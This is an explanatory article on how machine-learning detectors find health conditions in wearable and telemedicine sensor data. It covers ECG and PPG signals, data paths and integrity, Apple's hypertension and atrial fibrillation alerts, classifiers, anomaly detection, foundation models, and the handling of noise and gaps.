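# Machine-learning detection of health conditions from telemedicine data and sensor streams: reliability and data integrity

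## What is measured, and how it reaches a detector

Machine-learning detection of health conditions uses software, fitted to recorded examples, to look for signs of illness in measurements from the body. The measurements come from watches, adhesive patches, glucose sensors, home blood pressure cuffs and bedside hospital monitors. Devices like these that send their measurements over a network make up the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT). Telemedicine, which is care by phone or internet, adds recordings that patients make at home and send in.

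A detector is software that takes in measurements and may flag a fault in the equipment, an attack on the data, or a health condition such as an irregular heartbeat. Detectors are useful because a sensor that reports heart rate once a second produces 86,400 values a day for each patient, more than any nurse or doctor could read.

### The signals

Most of the physiological data from consumer watches and rings comes from electrodes, light sensors and accelerometers, according to *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025).

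An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. An electrical impulse spreads through the heart at each beat, so the recording shows how fast the heart is beating and whether its rhythm is normal. A standard hospital ECG records 12 leads, or views of the heart, for ten seconds. A portable Holter monitor records for a day or several days. A watch records a single lead for about 30 seconds, using one electrode on its back that rests against the wrist and another that the wearer touches with the opposite hand. A single lead is enough to look for atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often causes no symptoms.

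In photoplethysmography (PPG), a small lamp shines into the skin and a detector beside it measures how much light comes back. Blood flowing through the arteries absorbs light, as *Optical Biosensors* explains, so the reflection dims slightly with every pulse. At the wrist, PPG records each pulse of blood a fraction of a second after the ECG records the electrical event that triggers the heartbeat. The PPG wave has no units. Its timing gives heart rate fairly directly, but breathing rate and blood pressure take further calculation.

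Pulse oximetry is PPG with two colours of light. *Wearables for Telemonitoring in ATTR-Amyloidosis* lists the typical wavelengths as about 660 nanometres for red and about 850 for infrared. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs the two colours differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Comparing how much of each colour is absorbed gives an estimate of oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.

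A continuous glucose sensor sits just under the skin and measures sugar in the fluid between the cells. Software uses this measurement to estimate the level in the blood. People with diabetes use the result to decide when to eat and how much insulin to take. In June, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) widened access by clearing the first over-the-counter glucose sensor for children, which is for people aged two and over who do not use insulin.

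Accelerometers measure acceleration along three axes. Software turns this into steps, posture and activity.

Very little of what a watch displays is a raw measurement. Jamieson and colleagues point out that most of the figures come from proprietary algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect, and manufacturers change those algorithms in routine updates. A figure can therefore shift after an update even when nothing about the wearer has changed.

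### Streams and single recordings

The word "continuous" is used for different patterns of measurement. In the comparison by Jamieson and colleagues, watches and bands from Polar and Whoop measured resting heart rate every second, Apple's and Samsung's every five minutes, and Withings's every ten. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026), a review of 32 studies of wearable monitors on hospital wards, counted monitoring as continuous if the device collected data automatically throughout, without a nurse making spot checks. Its "near-continuous" category allowed for gaps when the patient took the device off, the battery ran down or the connection failed.

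Other telemedicine data arrives as a single file, such as a 30-second ECG recorded at home or a cough recorded on a phone. The detector then has no earlier readings from that day for comparison and no later ones to show whether an abnormality persists. The patient also chooses when to record, so the file will not include an episode of AF that ended an hour earlier. However, someone making a deliberate recording can sit still and repeat a bad one, which is not possible when a sensor records a person who is sleeping or walking.

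Sparse measurement can miss many drops in blood oxygen. In one ward study that Dong and Yang reviewed, continuous monitoring of patients recovering from abdominal surgery found oxygen saturation below 92% in 98% of them, while routine nurse observations found it in 16%. Some of the additional episodes were serious, with about half the patients staying below 85% for more than ten minutes at a stretch. But studies of this kind did not consistently report whether anyone examined or treated the patient as a result, so these figures do not establish that detecting the drops helped.

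### The path of a reading

A reading passes through equipment belonging to several organisations before a clinician sees it. Cawthra, Grayson and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed public description in *Securing Telehealth Remote Patient Monitoring Ecosystem*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They built a laboratory model of a home monitoring programme with three parties: the patient at home, a telehealth company that runs the monitoring platform, and the hospital or clinic that enrolled the patient. The table shows the steps a glucose reading goes through in this model, though not every programme has all of them.

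| Step | What happens to the reading | Who controls the step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The device measures the patient's glucose | The patient uses the device; the telehealth company supplies and configures it |
| Phone, tablet or gateway | The device passes the reading on by Bluetooth, and the phone or tablet sends it over a mobile network or home broadband. Devices with their own SIM card skip this step | The telehealth company manages the tablet or phone it supplies; the patient runs the home router |
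| Manufacturer's server | In some programmes the device maker stores the reading until the platform collects it | The device manufacturer |
| Platform server and detector | The platform matches the reading to a patient and a doctor, checks it, and sends an alert if it is worrying | The telehealth company |
| Clinician's screen | The doctor receives the alert, or finds the reading later on a dashboard | The telehealth company runs the dashboard; the hospital or clinic runs the staff and their computers |
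| Patient record | The doctor updates the record, changes the care plan and calls the patient | The hospital or clinic |

The hospital or clinic is responsible for the safety of the whole arrangement but directly controls only the last part of it. It cannot dictate how the telehealth provider secures its servers, let alone how a patient sets up a router. Cawthra and colleagues recommend questionnaires or audits before signing with a provider. Their model assumed that the provider's protections were adequate and added none to the provider's systems, so it describes the data's path well but is weaker evidence about how safe those systems are.

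Detectors can also run on the watch, on the phone or inside the hospital. The location matters because a detector can only use the data that reaches it. Software on the platform server receives a number, a time and a device identifier. If the number changed on the way, the software cannot check it directly against the original.

Alerts can also fail to get from the detector to the person. The FDA (2025) warned of reports that users of glucose monitors and insulin pumps had not received or had not heard alerts on their smartphones. The causes included "do not disturb" settings, newly connected earphones or car audio, and operating system updates that the medical app did not support. A patient may then sleep through dangerously low blood sugar even though the sensor and the detector both worked. The agency advised users to check their alert settings at least once a month.

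### Three causes of an abnormal reading

A glucose sensor may report a dangerously low value because the patient's blood sugar has fallen, because the sensor is faulty, or because something between the sensor and the screen has changed the number, its time or the name attached to it. Both *Intelligent Fusion* (2026), which proposes software for telling such cases apart, and *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026), a set of test recordings with simulated attacks, start from this three-way division. An ordinary anomaly detector can establish that a reading is unusual, but not which of these causes produced it.

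If the patient's condition has changed, speed matters most. Someone with low blood sugar needs sugar at once, and a ward patient whose oxygen level is falling needs a nurse at the bedside, so time spent doubting the equipment delays their care.

The same quick response can do harm if the sensor is wrong. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* covers certain Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that read lower than the true glucose level. A person who trusts such a reading may eat unnecessary carbohydrate or skip insulin they need. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. The reading should be checked with a different instrument and the faulty sensor then replaced. The FDA told patients to use a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms.

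Equipment trouble is also very common. In a ward study of a chest patch described by Dong and Yang, 878 of 972 alerts (90.3%) were technical or system alerts unrelated to the patient's vital signs. Unlike those alerts, plausible but wrong values, such as the low glucose readings, come with no label marking them as equipment problems.

Data integrity means that a reading is complete, unaltered, current and tied to the right device and patient. An attacker could violate it by substituting false values (false data injection) or by presenting a genuine old recording as live (replay). Ugwuabonyi and Perkins describe real attacks of this kind as uncommon. Integrity can also fail without an attacker. Nova Biomedical (2026) announced a correction to a hospital glucose meter because of a software fault. When a nurse scanned a patient's barcode, the previous patient's details could stay on the screen,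 and if the nurse accepted them, the result went into the wrong record. Even if the glucose value was accurate, one patient might then receive insulin based on another's result, while the patient who needed treatment went without it.

If a reading is altered after it leaves the sensor, a new measurement taken by hand is still enough to decide what the patient needs in the next few minutes. Replacing the sensor would not help, because the sensor works. Someone has to find where on the path the data changed. Until then, every other reading that took the same route is in doubt, including the normal ones, since altered data can hide an illness as easily as imitate one.

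Medical events, sensor faults and attacks can be mistaken for one another. *Intelligent Fusion* notes that a sudden drop in a heart-rate signal can look like a cardiac emergency when the sensor has malfunctioned, and that software monitoring only network traffic cannot distinguish data lost to an attack from data lost to a dead battery. Comparing sensors is one way to separate the causes. A real change in heart rate should appear in both the ECG and the PPG, whereas a loose PPG sensor, or tampering with the PPG stream alone, leaves the ECG unchanged. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins treat this as an idealisation, because sensors differ in delay and noise, and an attacker who alters both signals consistently leaves no mismatch to detect.

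### Sensitivity and specificity

Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its flags with a reference standard, the trusted measurement or diagnosis. For AF this would usually be a cardiologist's reading of an ECG. Each person falls into one of four groups. The invented counts below are for a detector that has checked 1,000 people, 50 of whom have AF.

| | Has AF | Does not have AF |
|---|---|---|
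| Detector flags AF | 45 | 38 |
| Detector does not flag AF | 5 | 912 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition that the detector flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition that it leaves unflagged, here 912 out of 950, or 96%. The five people in the bottom left are missed cases, and the 38 in the top right are false alarms. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flag is correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the condition is, and in this example it is only 45 out of 83, or 54%.

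A detector's sensitivity on streaming data can depend on whether the researchers count people, episodes of AF or ten-second stretches of signal. A detector that catches one long episode but misses three short ones in the same person scores very differently on each. The reference standard can also be wrong. On wards it is often a nurse's count of breaths, which Dong and Yang note varies with how long the nurse counts, how the nurse rounds and whether the patient knows about the count. When the patch and the nurse disagree, either may be wrong.

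### Who receives the alert

A correct flag is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and hospital wards, home monitoring and consumer watches differ a great deal in this respect.

On a ward, a nurse can walk to the bed, look at the patient and check the sensor in a minute or two. Several of the systems that Dong and Yang reviewed sent alerts to nurses' phones, and one passed an unanswered alert on to other nurses and then to the unit manager. The delays have other causes. Some systems raised an alert only after a reading had stayed abnormal for 14 minutes, to ignore brief disturbances. Others sent no alarms and relied on nurses to review the trends twice a shift. An alert also does not guarantee a response. In a trial with 400 patients, 28% of the cases in the monitored group had no documented acknowledgement or response by a nurse to an alert.

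In the home-monitoring model by Cawthra and colleagues, a worrying reading alerts the patient's doctor, who then has to reach the patient by phone or video. If a reading triggers no alert, the doctor doesn't see it until they next open the dashboard. No trained person is there to see whether the patient looks ill or the sensor has come loose. Glucose monitoring is a partial exception, because the alert also goes to the patient or a family member, who can check with a meter and act within minutes.

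The wearer of a consumer watch is usually the only person who receives its alerts. Jamieson and colleagues observe that manufacturers design and sell these devices mainly for individual use. No clinic is necessarily expecting the data, so the wearer has to notice the message, judge whether it is serious and arrange an appointment, which may take days or weeks. That delay is often tolerable for possible AF, where the aim is to prevent a later stroke, but it would not be for a collapse in blood oxygen.

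## How a detector turns a sensor stream into an alert

A detector uses thousands of measurements to decide whether to send an alert. Most detectors do this in similar stages. Software filters out signal that is too poor to use and divides the rest into stretches called windows. For each window, it calculates features, which are numbers that summarise the signal, such as the average heart rate. A model converts the features into a score. The software then combines the scores from several windows and compares the result with a threshold.

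The Apple Watch's high blood pressure alert, which the FDA cleared in September 2025, uses all of these stages, and Apple has published an outline of them.

### Apple's hypertension feature

Hypertension, or long-term high blood pressure, usually causes no symptoms but raises the risk of heart attack, stroke and kidney disease. Apple (2025) explains in *Hypertension Notification Feature on Apple Watch* that the software examines 30 days of PPG recordings for patterns that suggest hypertension. The watch has no cuff and does not measure blood pressure.

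A PPG sensor picks up arm movements along with the pulse, so the watch checks its accelerometer and uses only recordings made while the wearer is sitting still. Room light can also reach the sensor. *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which draws on Apple Watch recordings from a large research study, describes a correction for this called dark subtraction.

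The watch records a 60-second window about every two hours. Each window contains about 70 pulse waves at an ordinary heart rate, enough to show their typical shape. The gaps between windows matter little because hypertension lasts for months or years.

A neural network then converts each window into features. According to the FDA (2025) clearance summary, Apple trained this network on recordings from more than 86,000 people, without any blood pressure readings. A network can learn from unlabelled recordings if the recordings supply the training task. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad and Elachqar, 2023) describes one such task for PPG and ECG. Training adjusts the network to produce similar features from two slightly distorted recordings of the same person, and different features from recordings of different people. The resulting features capture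 lasting properties of a person's pulse wave and leave out much of the noise. In its outline of the hypertension feature, Apple names the general approach, self-supervised learning, but not the exact task.

The scoring stage does need blood pressure readings. Apple collected PPG recordings and home cuff measurements from more than 9,800 people and fitted linear models to them. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

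score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values are the features, the w values are their weights and b is a constant. Fitting the model means choosing weights that give high scores to people whose cuff readings show hypertension and low scores to everyone else. A linear model has far fewer weights than a deep network, so Apple could use about a ninth as many labelled participants as unlabelled ones.

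The watch scores each window and the iPhone combines the scores. The software leaves out windows from sleep, because the risk models were trained on waking data, and averages the rest over 30 days. One window every two hours gives at most 360 windows in 30 days. If 100 usable windows remained and their errors were independent, averaging would reduce the random error to a tenth of that in a single window (1/√100). But averaging cannot remove an error that is the same in every window. If someone without hypertension has a pulse wave that resembles that of a person with hypertension, the scores will be too high all month, and so will their average.

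The software notifies the wearer if the average is above the threshold. Apple chose a threshold that limits false alarms, so the software missed more than half of the people with hypertension in its validation study. After a notification, the wearer can log readings from a blood pressure cuff in the phone's Health app and show them to a doctor.

The 30-day periods do not overlap, which can delay an alert. If someone's blood pressure rises on day 20, only the last third of that period reflects the change, and the first full period of raised pressure ends 40 days after the rise. Some wearers also never get a result. The *Review Summary* (2026) of the same validation study by Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), lists 83 of 1,942 participants with too little data for a judgement, 15 of whom had hypertension. In daily use these people would receive no notification,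 just like people with low scores.

### Atrial fibrillation: an optical alert, then an ECG

Atrial fibrillation (AF) can start and stop within hours, so a month-long average would be a poor way to detect it. Apple's irregular rhythm alert uses a faster rule, described in *Using Apple Watch for Arrhythmia Detection* (Apple, 2020).

The watch uses PPG to record a tachogram, a plot of the time between heartbeats, every two to four hours if the wearer is still enough. A classifier labels each tachogram as regular or irregular. After an irregular one, the watch records more as often as it can, but at least 15 minutes apart. The watch notifies the wearer if five out of six consecutive tachograms within 48 hours are irregular. Two regular ones reset the count. Version 2.0 of the feature still has a tachogram classifier and a confirmation cycle, according to a copy of the FDA's description on Innolitics's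 website.

Requiring several irregular tachograms prevents most chance errors from triggering an alert. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier wrongly labelled one in ten regular tachograms as irregular. After one such error, at least four of the next five tachograms would also have to be wrong to produce an alert. If the errors were independent, this would follow about one in 2,200 initial errors. But the rule also sets a minimum duration. Five tachograms at 15-minute intervals span an hour, so a single 40-minute episode of AF cannot trigger the alert.

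Repeating the check doesn't prevent a false AF alert when a different heart condition makes the pulse irregular. In part of the Apple Heart Study, 57 people received a notification while wearing an ECG patch. The patch showed AF in 45 of them and another clinically relevant rhythm disturbance in 11.

The notification should therefore lead to an ECG. PPG shows only when blood reaches the wrist, whereas an ECG can also show the electrical activity of the heart's upper chambers, where AF arises. Many watches can record an ECG and label it normal rhythm, AF or inconclusive, and a physician then reviews it. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, 2026) notes that European and American guidelines accept an AF diagnosis from a physician-reviewed single-lead ECG, but not from an optical notification alone. The *2026 Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS) Guidelines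 (Part I)* (2026) also require a confirmatory ECG.

Physician review can overturn the software's result. Stump and colleagues show an ECG that a Samsung watch labelled as AF. A specialist who read the trace found a normal rhythm with one premature beat, which spared the patient unnecessary tests or treatment. Physicians can also read many traces that the software cannot classify. In one Apple Watch study covered by *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*, 27.9% of initial recordings were unclassifiable, and physician review cut this to 1.6%. Physicians also make mistakes. *Interrater agreement in atrial fibrillation diagnosis using one-week single-lead patch ECG monitoring*, a study within a Norwegian screening trial, includes one recording whose diagnosis experts changed from AF to normal rhythm and another whose diagnosis they changed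 from normal rhythm to AF.

The ECG also has to be recorded soon after the notification. The Apple Heart Study followed 419,297 people and mailed ECG patches to those who received a notification. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that AF appeared in 34% of the 450 people who returned a patch with usable data. But when a notification came while the person was already wearing the patch, the ECG showed AF 84% of the time. Much of the difference is probably due to AF that had stopped before the patch arrived.

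Smartwatches find additional cases of atrial fibrillation, as the EQUAL trial found among older adults in the Netherlands (summarized in *Atrial Fibrillation and Cognitive Decline*), but someone has to read the resulting ECGs. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that half a billion smartwatches worldwide have PPG sensors. In the Apple Heart Study, 0.52% of participants received a notification over about four months. At that rate, 2.6 million of half a billion wearers would be notified and need an ECG.

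### Fixed limits and early warning scores

Both Apple features depend on models fitted to data, but the simplest detectors compare a measurement with fixed limits. *Consumer-facing Diagnostic Sensors in a Patient with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator* gives the Apple Watch's heart rate limits as 40 and 120 beats per minute. Such a detector needs no training data, only an expert's judgement about where to set the limits, and anyone who receives an alert can see why.

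A detector that checks each measurement separately can miss a patient with several small abnormalities. Early warning scores, which hospitals use to find patients who are getting worse, add these abnormalities up. The UK's National Early Warning Score 2 gives each of several vital signs zero to three points, depending on how far the reading is from the normal range. A pulse of 112 scores two points, a breathing rate of 22 scores two and an oxygen saturation of 95% scores one. None of these readings would be alarming alone, but they add up to five points, which is enough to require an urgent review.

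The score also includes blood pressure, temperature, consciousness and whether the patient is receiving oxygen. A chest patch or wristband measures only some of these, so a nurse has to enter the rest. Like the fixed limits, the score treats a given reading the same way for every adult, whatever is normal for that person.

### Classifiers that learn from labelled examples

A supervised classifier learns from recordings already labeled with the right answer, such as "AF" or "no AF". It can find combinations of features that no expert would think to write down, but it needs enough examples of the illness from enough different people.

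In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly, and patients can deteriorate over days or weeks as fluid builds up. For *Noninvasive Multiparameter Monitoring for the Detection of Decompensated Heart Failure*, Herkert, van Leunen and colleagues (2025) gave wristbands to heart failure patients leaving hospital and analysed data from 17 of them over about three months. They cut the recordings into 14-day windows and calculated the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each measurement, giving 32 features per window. Only nine of the 1,218 windows were labelled as a deterioration or death, and the other 1,209 came from stable periods.

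A classifier can be right more than 99% of the time on such data by never raising an alert. The researchers therefore tried repeating the rare examples, discarding many of the common ones, and penalizing missed events more heavily during training. They chose a random forest, in which 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, vote on the answer. Trained with the rare examples repeated, it reached a sensitivity of 96% when they held back a fifth of the windows at a time for testing.

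They then trained the model on 16 patients and tested it on the seventeenth, repeating this for each patient in turn. Sensitivity fell to 5.3%, with a specificity of 97.2%. This test is more realistic than the first, because a detector will be used on people who were not in its training data. Part of the fall probably comes from overlap between windows in the first test. Seventeen people followed for 92 days provide only about 110 separate fortnights, so many of the 1,218 windows must have shared days, and the first test could include near-copies of the training data.

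Herkert and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to the small number of events and to poor data. Only 46% of the heart rate data and 14% of the breathing data were of high quality. Nine events were too few to show whether a wristband can detect worsening heart failure, whichever classifier was used.

### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary data looks like and flags whatever differs from it, so it needs few or no examples of illness. The same methods can be used to look for faulty sensors or altered readings.

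An isolation forest does this with random cuts. The software picks a feature at random, picks a random value within its range, and divides the windows at that value. It keeps dividing each part until every window is alone. A window with a heart rate of 140 and no steps will usually end up alone after a few cuts, because few others resemble it, although a rate of 140 is ordinary during a run and a lack of steps is ordinary in a chair. Typical windows take many more cuts to separate. The software repeats the process with many sets of random cuts and calculates

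anomaly score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the window and c is the number expected for a data set of that size. A score near 1 marks an unusual window, and a score well below 0.5 an ordinary one. The training data can include some abnormal windows as long as they are rare.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a window into a small set of numbers and rebuilds the window from them. After training on normal recordings, it rebuilds similar ones accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the anomaly score. The training data has to be mostly normal, or the network will learn to rebuild abnormal patterns too.

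A forecasting detector predicts the next reading and flags a large difference between prediction and measurement. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, writing in *ERCIM News*, built one from the readings of five devices on 11 patients. Their network takes three minutes of data from all the sensors and predicts the next value of each. Using the sensors together helps because a rise in one signal may be predictable from another. The researchers used labelled data to set a separate threshold for each sensor.

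Those labels came from a rule rather than from doctors. Koltai and colleagues called a reading anomalous if it differed from the previous one by more than a chosen amount. When they trained the model on data from one or two simulated hospitals, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, came close to the maximum of 1. This is good evidence that the detector finds sudden jumps but no evidence that it finds illness, since a jump can come from a loose sensor and a patient can deteriorate without one. For example, if a heart rate rises by one beat per minute every hour, each new reading is close to what one would predict from the last three minutes.

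The heart failure study also included an anomaly detector, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data and flags what falls outside. On the unaltered data, it flagged 30% of the stable windows and none of the nine that preceded an event. When the researchers discarded many of the stable windows, its sensitivity rose to 99%. This large change reflects the shortage of events more than the method itself.

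### Models pretrained on wearable data

Labelled recordings are scarce, but watch companies hold enormous amounts of unlabelled data. A pretrained or "foundation" model learns general features from this data, and researchers then fit a small model on top of it for each condition. Apple's hypertension feature was built this way, and researchers are now trying to detect dozens of conditions at once with the same approach.

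Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 Apple Watch users. Its input was a week of hourly values for 27 measures, such as step count, walking speed and resting heart rate, with no raw sensor signal. They argue that many health states show up in behaviour over days and weeks, which a minute of PPG cannot capture. They tested the model on 57 tasks, including past diagnoses, sleep quality and pregnancy. It was strongest on tasks closely tied to behaviour, such as sleep, and combining it with a PPG model improved most results.

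The largest effort so far is Google's SensorFM, described in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It was trained on data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. Its input is a day of minute-by-minute values for 34 measures. During training, the software hides parts of the day and the model fills them in from the rest. Erturk and colleagues had tried a similar method, but it performed poorly on their data. They suspected that it put too much weight on measures that are always present and too little on rare but informative ones, such as fitness estimates from outdoor workouts. They used the same-person matching task instead.

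Narayanswamy and colleagues tested SensorFM on 35 tasks with data from 13,985 other people. They compared it with a conventional model built on 680 hand-designed daily features and a model given only each person's age, sex, body mass index and race. The table shows some of the results as AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the condition higher than a random person without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

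| Condition | Age, sex, body mass index and race only | Hand-designed sensor features | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Diabetes | 0.688 | 0.727 | 0.763 |
| Insulin resistance | 0.717 | 0.710 | 0.761 |
| Pre-diabetes | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.704 |
| High blood fats | 0.688 | 0.643 | 0.674 |
| Mild depression | 0.653 | 0.682 | 0.726 |

SensorFM beat the hand-designed features on 34 of the 35 tasks, which is strong evidence that pretraining produces better features. For hypertension, however, the model gained only 0.024 over four basic personal facts that a short questionnaire could collect, about as much as its results varied between test groups. For pre-diabetes and high blood fats, the four facts alone did better. The hypertension result can't be used to judge Apple's method, because SensorFM uses minute-by-minute summaries that omit the shape of the pulse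 wave. Many diagnoses were self-reported, so some labels may be wrong.

Going from the smallest model and data set to the largest raised the hypertension AUROC from 0.698 to 0.786. Narayanswamy and colleagues also had AI agents write and test small models that use SensorFM's output. After more than 30,000 experiments, the agents' models beat a standard linear model on 16 of 20 yes-or-no tasks. Linear models were still more common than complex ones among the agents' best solutions, probably because so few people had labelled data.

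Other projects use different sensors. *Inertia-1* (2026) uses 18.2 million hours of accelerometer data to compare sensor positions, sampling rates and window lengths. One test task is detecting freezing of gait, a sudden inability to step that is common in Parkinson's disease. *BCG-FM* (2026) uses a bed sensor that picks up the tiny body movements caused by breathing and heartbeats. It reports that the artificial distortions used to train PPG models did not carry over to the bed sensor, so a training method that works for one signal may need reworking for another.

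These models mostly compare people with each other. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026), for example, represents the whole period with one set of numbers, the median of each feature over all of a person's days. That suits a lasting condition such as diabetes, but it hides the week in which someone became ill. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (2026) argues that the next models should follow each person's health over time. Narayanswamy and colleagues likewise warn against treating a model of a population as a forecast for an individual.

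### Personal baselines

A simpler way to follow one person is to compare new readings with that person's own history. Suppose two people each have a resting pulse of 69 this morning. Over the past two months, the first person's resting pulse had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3, where the standard deviation measures how much the readings usually vary. The second person's had a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 6. The distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

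first person: (69 − 60) / 3 = 3

second person: (69 − 72) / 6 = −0.5

The reading is very high for the first person but ordinary for the second. Fixed limits of 40 and 120 would flag neither. A single upper limit low enough to catch the first person's change, say 68, would flag the second person on most days.

If the first person's readings followed a normal distribution, a value at least this high would occur by chance about once in 740 days. Extreme values are more common in real readings, because fevers, late nights and alcohol all raise the pulse. The baseline is also only an estimate, and after five days of wear, one bad night can change the mean and standard deviation considerably.

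The designer then has to decide how quickly the baseline should adapt. If it is calculated from only the last two weeks of data, a slow deterioration becomes part of the baseline and never triggers an alert. If it stays fixed, the wearer may get alerts for months after starting a new medicine or giving up exercise.

### Why an anomaly is not a diagnosis

The first person's pulse of 69 is an anomaly. Even if the sensor is working properly, an infection, a hard workout the day before, pregnancy or a thyroid disorder could have caused it. Only some of these need treatment. To find out which one did, someone has to ask about symptoms or order a test that responds to only one of the causes, as an ECG does for AF.

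An illness can also be present without any anomaly. If someone had hypertension for years before buying a watch, their baseline already includes it. Every new reading will look normal for that person, and only a comparison with other people, or a cuff measurement, can show that their blood pressure is too high.

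## Dealing with noise, missing data and differences between people and devices

Sensor data contains false readings because people wear the devices while they walk, sleep and wash up, and it contains gaps because people often forget to charge them. Software has to deal with both problems before a detector can use the data.

### How faults imitate or hide illness

| Problem | What appears in the data | How it can look like illness | How it can hide illness |
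|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Extra waves in the PPG, often in time with the wearer's steps; spikes in the ECG | 120 steps a minute can pass for a heart rate of 120 | A true heart rate of 150 comes out as 120 |
| Poor contact | A weak or flat wave, or a heart rate of zero | A zero looks like a stopped heart | Oxygen falls while the sensor has no usable signal |
| Low battery | Recording stops, often overnight | The first reading after the gap looks like a sudden change | An episode of AF starts and ends during the gap |
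| Lost connection | Readings stop, then arrive late in a batch | An old abnormal reading looks current | The last normal reading stays on the screen |
| Sensor drift | Readings shift slowly in one direction | The shift looks like a gradual deterioration | The shift cancels out a real change |

Tattoo ink can block the light that a PPG sensor needs. *The Effect of Tattoos on Heart Rate Validity* tested 25 people who wore one optical sensor over a tattoo and another over bare skin. In nine of them, heart rate readings dropped to zero at rest. A detector that treats these zeros as real heart rates will report an emergency. Averaging the zeros with other readings gives a smaller error that is harder to notice. For example, if a tenth of the readings are zero and the rest are 70, the average is 63. The sensors over tattoos performed worst at rest and best during running, so keeping still does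 not prevent every error.

Drift is harder to spot because each reading looks plausible. Suppose a glucose sensor's readings become 2 mg/dL too high after one day, and the error grows by the same amount each day. After 14 days the sensor reads 28 mg/dL too high, so it shows a low level of 65 as a normal 93. A personal baseline that adapts to recent data will shift with the drift and hide it. Only a comparison with another instrument, such as a fingerprick meter, will reveal it.

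### Checking signal quality

A signal-quality check looks for these faults before the detector uses the data. The software can discard impossible heart rates, look for a flat or very weak wave, and use the accelerometer to find movement. It can also average all the pulses in a window and measure how closely each pulse matches the average. *Intelligent Fusion* notes that movement, posture and sensor position can account for most of the variation in a wrist PPG signal, so practical systems discard windows that fail such checks.

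A strict signal-quality check can discard signs of illness along with noise. In atrial fibrillation (AF), the heart fills unevenly between beats, so the pulses vary in size as well as timing. A check that requires pulses to match will therefore reject many of the windows that contain AF. Developers can test for this by running the check on recordings of known AF and counting how many it rejects.

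A clean signal can also give a wrong reading. Standard pulse oximeters cannot distinguish haemoglobin carrying oxygen from haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide. According to *Pulse Oximetry*, a review for clinicians who treat surgical patients, someone with carbon monoxide poisoning may therefore have a normal reading while dangerously short of oxygen. The error cannot be seen in the shape of the wave, and the diagnosis needs a blood test.

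### Reject, repair, fill or report no result

Discarding a noisy segment of sensor data avoids a false reading but leaves a gap. Miller, Whitney and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement of consumer wearable pulse oximeters across activity conditions and skin pigmentation*, measured oxygen saturation in 49 healthy adults who sat, walked on a treadmill and sat again. The Apple Watch Series 6 produced 244 of 245 scheduled readings during the first rest but only one of 245 during walking, because its app requires the wearer to keep still. During walking, a Garmin watch produced 82% of its scheduled readings. A Wellue finger sensor produced all of them, but they averaged about one percentage point below those of a hospital monitor.

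Some people with lung disease have low oxygen only when they exert themselves. The Apple Watch would miss this unless they stopped to take a reading. The Wellue sensor could catch it, but with some extra false alarms.

Software can also try to repair a segment, for example by subtracting the part of the PPG wave that matches the accelerometer signal. This works best when the pulse and the steps have different rhythms. If someone takes 110 steps a minute and their heart also beats 110 times a minute, removing the steps may remove the pulse too. Smoothing the signal can also remove the irregular beats that an AF detector needs. Repaired data looks clean, so the software should record which segments it has changed.

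Filling a gap keeps the stream complete, which many models require. The simplest method carries the last value forward until a new reading arrives. In the invented example below, an oximeter that normally updates every few seconds loses contact just after 10:02 and regains it just before 10:14. The detector raises an alert when oxygen saturation is below 92%.

| Time | True oxygen saturation | Value the detector receives |
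|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 95% | 95% |
| 10:02 | 94% | 94% |
| 10:04 | 92% | 94% (carried forward) |
| 10:06 | 90% | 94% (carried forward) |
| 10:08 | 88% | 94% (carried forward) |
| 10:10 | 87% | 94% (carried forward) |
| 10:12 | 89% | 94% (carried forward) |
| 10:14 | 93% | 93% |

The true saturation is below 92% at four of the eight times, but the detector never receives a value below 93%, so the average rises from 91% to 94%. Drawing a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap would hide the fall equally well, and software can't do that in real time because it needs the later reading.

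The FDA's draft guide for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends that an oximeter warn the user about an inadequate signal and about any reading that has gone more than 30 seconds without an update. In the example, that warning would appear before 10:03, while the patient's saturation was still above 92%. A detector needs the same information. Developers can give it the age of each reading and a marker for each missing value, and can limit how long it carries a value forward.

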